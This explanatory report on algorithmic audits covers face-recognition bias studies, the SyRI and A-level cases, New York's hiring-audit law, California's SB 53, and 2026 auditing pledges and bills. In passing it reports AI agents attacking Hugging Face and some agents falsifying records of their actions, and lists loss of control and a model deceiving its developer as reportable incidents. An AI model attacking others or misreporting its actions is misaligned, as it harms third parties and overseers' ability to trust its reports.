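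They concluded that concrete change was fairly uncommon and that journalists achieved the most. One investigation led to the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order stopping Idaho from using an algorithm to cut welfare for people with developmental disabilities. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

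The effects of academic audits were usually unclear, but a study of Indian loan apps may have helped persuade Google to restrict the personal data such apps can collect. Some of the study's authors worked for large technology companies.

Audits that were followed by change tended to name a specific system, set out what its owner should do, and reach people who could put pressure on the owner. These features mattered more than the details of the measurement and, in the view of Birhane and colleagues, more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company or whether the audit came before or after launch. Insiders can reach the engineers early but may fail to convince their managers. Companies can easily ignore outsiders, even though outsiders can speak freely.

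This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Birhane and colleagues do not say how many of the 341 audits led to a change, so "uncommon" is a judgement rather than a measured rate. They compared a broad sample of academic work with famous examples from elsewhere, and newsrooms and campaign groups often become famous because their work has had effects. A fairer comparison would include newspaper investigations that named a company and demanded a remedy but did not get one.

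### Testing the face products again

*Gender Shades* is a test case for the advice on naming companies. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017, without naming the companies in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. They gave the companies a private warning with a deadline, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw.

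Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the three products in August 2018. They added products from two companies that the original study had not tested, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Product | Named in *Gender Shades*? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
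| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate fell at each of the three named companies, so their improvements did not come from sacrificing accuracy for other groups.

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved. The table therefore can't be read as an experiment comparing three companies that were audited that year with two that weren't. The researchers also chose the two deliberately, Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos had therefore felt some of the pressure without being named.

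Even so, the named companies probably improved faster than Amazon. Each cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at least half. For Amazon to have done the same, its error rate would have had to start at about 63%, worse than tossing a coin. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is more direct evidence that the audit influenced them. These references do not show how much the companies would have improved without it.

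For the repair, IBM collected more varied training photos from the website Flickr, but the people in them had not agreed to this use. An audit that measures only error rates would show this as progress.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the results and made three main objections in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by a manager in its cloud-computing business, AWS.

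Amazon's first objection was that the researchers had tested how well its product guessed a person's sex, which Amazon calls facial analysis, and not the face recognition that police use. Amazon was right that a test of one cannot measure the accuracy of the other. According to DevClass, other researchers replied in an open letter that Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed otherwise and wanted companies to test such products properly on combinations of sex and skin type. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Concern about bias in face recognition was therefore reasonable for the industry, though the NIST results do not show how Amazon's own product performed.

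Amazon also complained that the paper did not state a confidence threshold. Its product gives a confidence score with each answer, and customers can ignore answers with low scores. Thresholds can greatly affect error rates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the researchers' 17%, because IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. But a threshold can also hide a problem. If a product gives low scores to many more dark-skinned women than white men, discarding those answers lowers the error rate, but the product remains less useful for those women. A company that reports accuracy above a threshold should also report how many people in each group fall below it.

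Finally, Amazon said the researchers had tested an outdated version, from before it made significant improvements in November 2018. It said it had since tested the system on more than 12,000 pictures of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Both sides could be right, because the researchers ran their test in August. But Amazon's post includes neither the error rates nor the pictures, so outsiders could not check the claim.

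The open letter had 26 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Amazon did not announce a pause until June 2020, during nationwide protests against racism in policing. IBM and Microsoft also announced limits that month. The audits had given campaigners an argument, but the companies did not give up customers until a much larger public movement pressured them to.

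### Taking a system to court

A judge can demand an explanation from people who have refused to give one. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal records from different agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government would not reveal how SyRI calculated risk. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

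The court held that the government had not made SyRI transparent enough for anyone to check. The groups did not have to show that the system made mistakes or discriminated, which they could hardly have done without seeing the model. Secrecy usually protects a system from an outside audit, but here it counted against the government. The court accepted, however, that the state could use new technology against fraud, and Dutch cities kept experimenting with it.

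Legal action can also work before a judge hears the case. When the pandemic stopped British school-leavers from sitting A-level exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set their grades. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results and set almost 40% of grades lower than teachers had recommended. Foxglove supported a student's legal challenge, and the government abandoned the grades four days after students received them.

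Birhane and colleagues count this among Foxglove's successes, but the lawsuit was only one source of pressure. Students were protesting, and angry parents were contacting members of parliament. Everyone affected got their result on the same morning and could compare it with their teacher's prediction. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm usually has nothing to compare the decision with, and may not know that an algorithm was involved.

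AI developers now also face lawsuits from state governments. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). On 16 November, California sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

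METR's investigation of the attack may not help the court much, because it did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which is what California is complaining about. A court can order a company to hand over documents on subjects that an invited evaluator agreed not to examine. But such cases can take years, and AI companies release new models every few months.

### New York's hiring law

A law can require an audit before anyone sues. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its bias-audit law for hiring tools. Employers that use these tools must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

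Researchers led by Lucas Wright had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices to candidates. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. From the outside, an employer that does not use such a tool looks the same as one that uses one and publishes nothing. The researchers called this "null compliance".

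The New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The department was wrong to rely on complaints, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about. An employer that fails to give notice is therefore less likely to be reported.

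An employer that complies with this law has little else to answer for under it, because the law sets no pass mark and the employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination, and a published gap between groups could give a rejected candidate evidence for a lawsuit. That risk gives employers a reason to decide that the audit law does not apply to them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, so a large company may find it cheaper not to publish.

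### When companies must report incidents

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier AI models to publish their safety plans and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency-services office, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit.

As passed, the law covers only four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

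It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. It injured nobody, so the best argument for including it is that some agents falsified records of their actions. A chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline would not qualify, nor would a hiring tool that rejects women.

A narrow definition limits the number of trivial reports officials receive, and companies are more likely to comply with clear duties. But near misses are often the most useful incidents to learn from, because they reveal a weakness before anyone dies. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so researchers must rely on the state's summaries.

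The federal government has started to build its own system for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Hashim and Irwin report that the task force assigned Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up the reporting.

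### An auditor by 31 December

The White House accord of September 2026 promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on dates. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

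A board committee can hold a chief executive to account, because a board can question and dismiss one. But directors have duties to the company, and the accord gives people outside the company no way to demand an answer. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits. Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due. The companies will write those standards themselves.

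As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not say who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Anthropic could presumably cite its work with either Accenture or METR, although the two have very different commercial interests.

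Federal officials also review frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order from June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework. Without access to it, outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged a model strictly or whether they treated two companies alike.

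Three bills before Congress would give the government firmer powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
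| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

Any of these would connect a finding to someone who could stop a release, which neither the accord nor SB 53 does. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In early December, it was the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. All three concern advanced AI models, so they would do little for someone wrongly flagged by a welfare department's risk score.

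### Who checks the auditors

If an audit can block a product, the auditor also needs to answer to someone. An outside auditor can do serious damage by wrongly accusing a company, and more by wrongly clearing a product. At present, journalists answer to editors and the libel courts, academics to peer reviewers, and commercial auditors mainly to their clients.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in the field what should change. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 11 said they were auditors who had no contract with the company they audited. Most respondents were American. The survey therefore reflects the opinions of American researchers and campaigners better than those of auditors in general. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute,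 doubted that the profession existed yet and called AI auditing "sort of an aspirational category".

The researchers recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, and public disclosure of the main findings so that others could review them. They also wanted companies to tell people when they are subject to an algorithm's decisions, and auditors to involve those most likely to be harmed. They recommended collecting reports of actual harm and creating a formal system to evaluate and "potentially" accredit auditors.

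Accreditation would help employers and hospitals recognise a competent auditor. Auditors could also lose their licences, but that threat did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Raji and colleagues have proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, similar to the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Such a board would be more useful than accreditation because it could repeat some of an auditor's tests and punish bad work.

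Accreditation could also exclude outside investigators. ProPublica's reporters were not accredited auditors, and neither was the artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced film scenes. If only licensed auditors could test products or get legal protection, companies would face less scrutiny. Most people with enough expertise to write the licensing exam would also come from the industry or from firms that sell audits.

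Auditors should need accreditation only when a law relies on their audit, for example to approve a model for release. Other auditors can answer for their work by publishing their data and methods, as ProPublica did.

### Do standards have to come first?

Companies have argued that compulsory audits are premature. When New York was writing the rules for its hiring law, BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Workday, said independent audits were not feasible because the field was new and had no agreed standards or professional bodies. Without an agreed standard, auditors have to invent their own, and two honest auditors may reach opposite verdicts on the same product, as Northpointe and ProPublica did using the same data.

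The history of financial auditing suggests that a government can require audits before the auditing profession has matured. In 1933, the United States began requiring companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. The accounting profession wrote its first general auditing standards over the following fifteen years or so, partly in response to a scandal, and Congress created the board that inspects auditors only in 2002. If Congress had waited for the profession to mature before requiring audits, it might have waited a long time, since few companies pay for a strict audit that nobody requires. But accountants had generations of practice in checking accounts by 1933, and evaluators of frontier AI have nothing comparable.

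The argument is therefore much stronger for some audits than for others. Hospitals know how to compare a sepsis score with patients' records, and employers can calculate pass rates, so a legislature could require those tests now. New York did require pass rates, but its law failed mainly because employers could exempt themselves and the city hardly checked, and more detailed standards would not have fixed either problem.

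A law on the dangers of frontier models could start by requiring developers to give evaluators access and to publish what the evaluators tested, what they found and how the company responded. It could add pass marks once evaluation methods improve. Until then, a regulator would still need the power to stop a release, and would have to use it on uncertain evidence.
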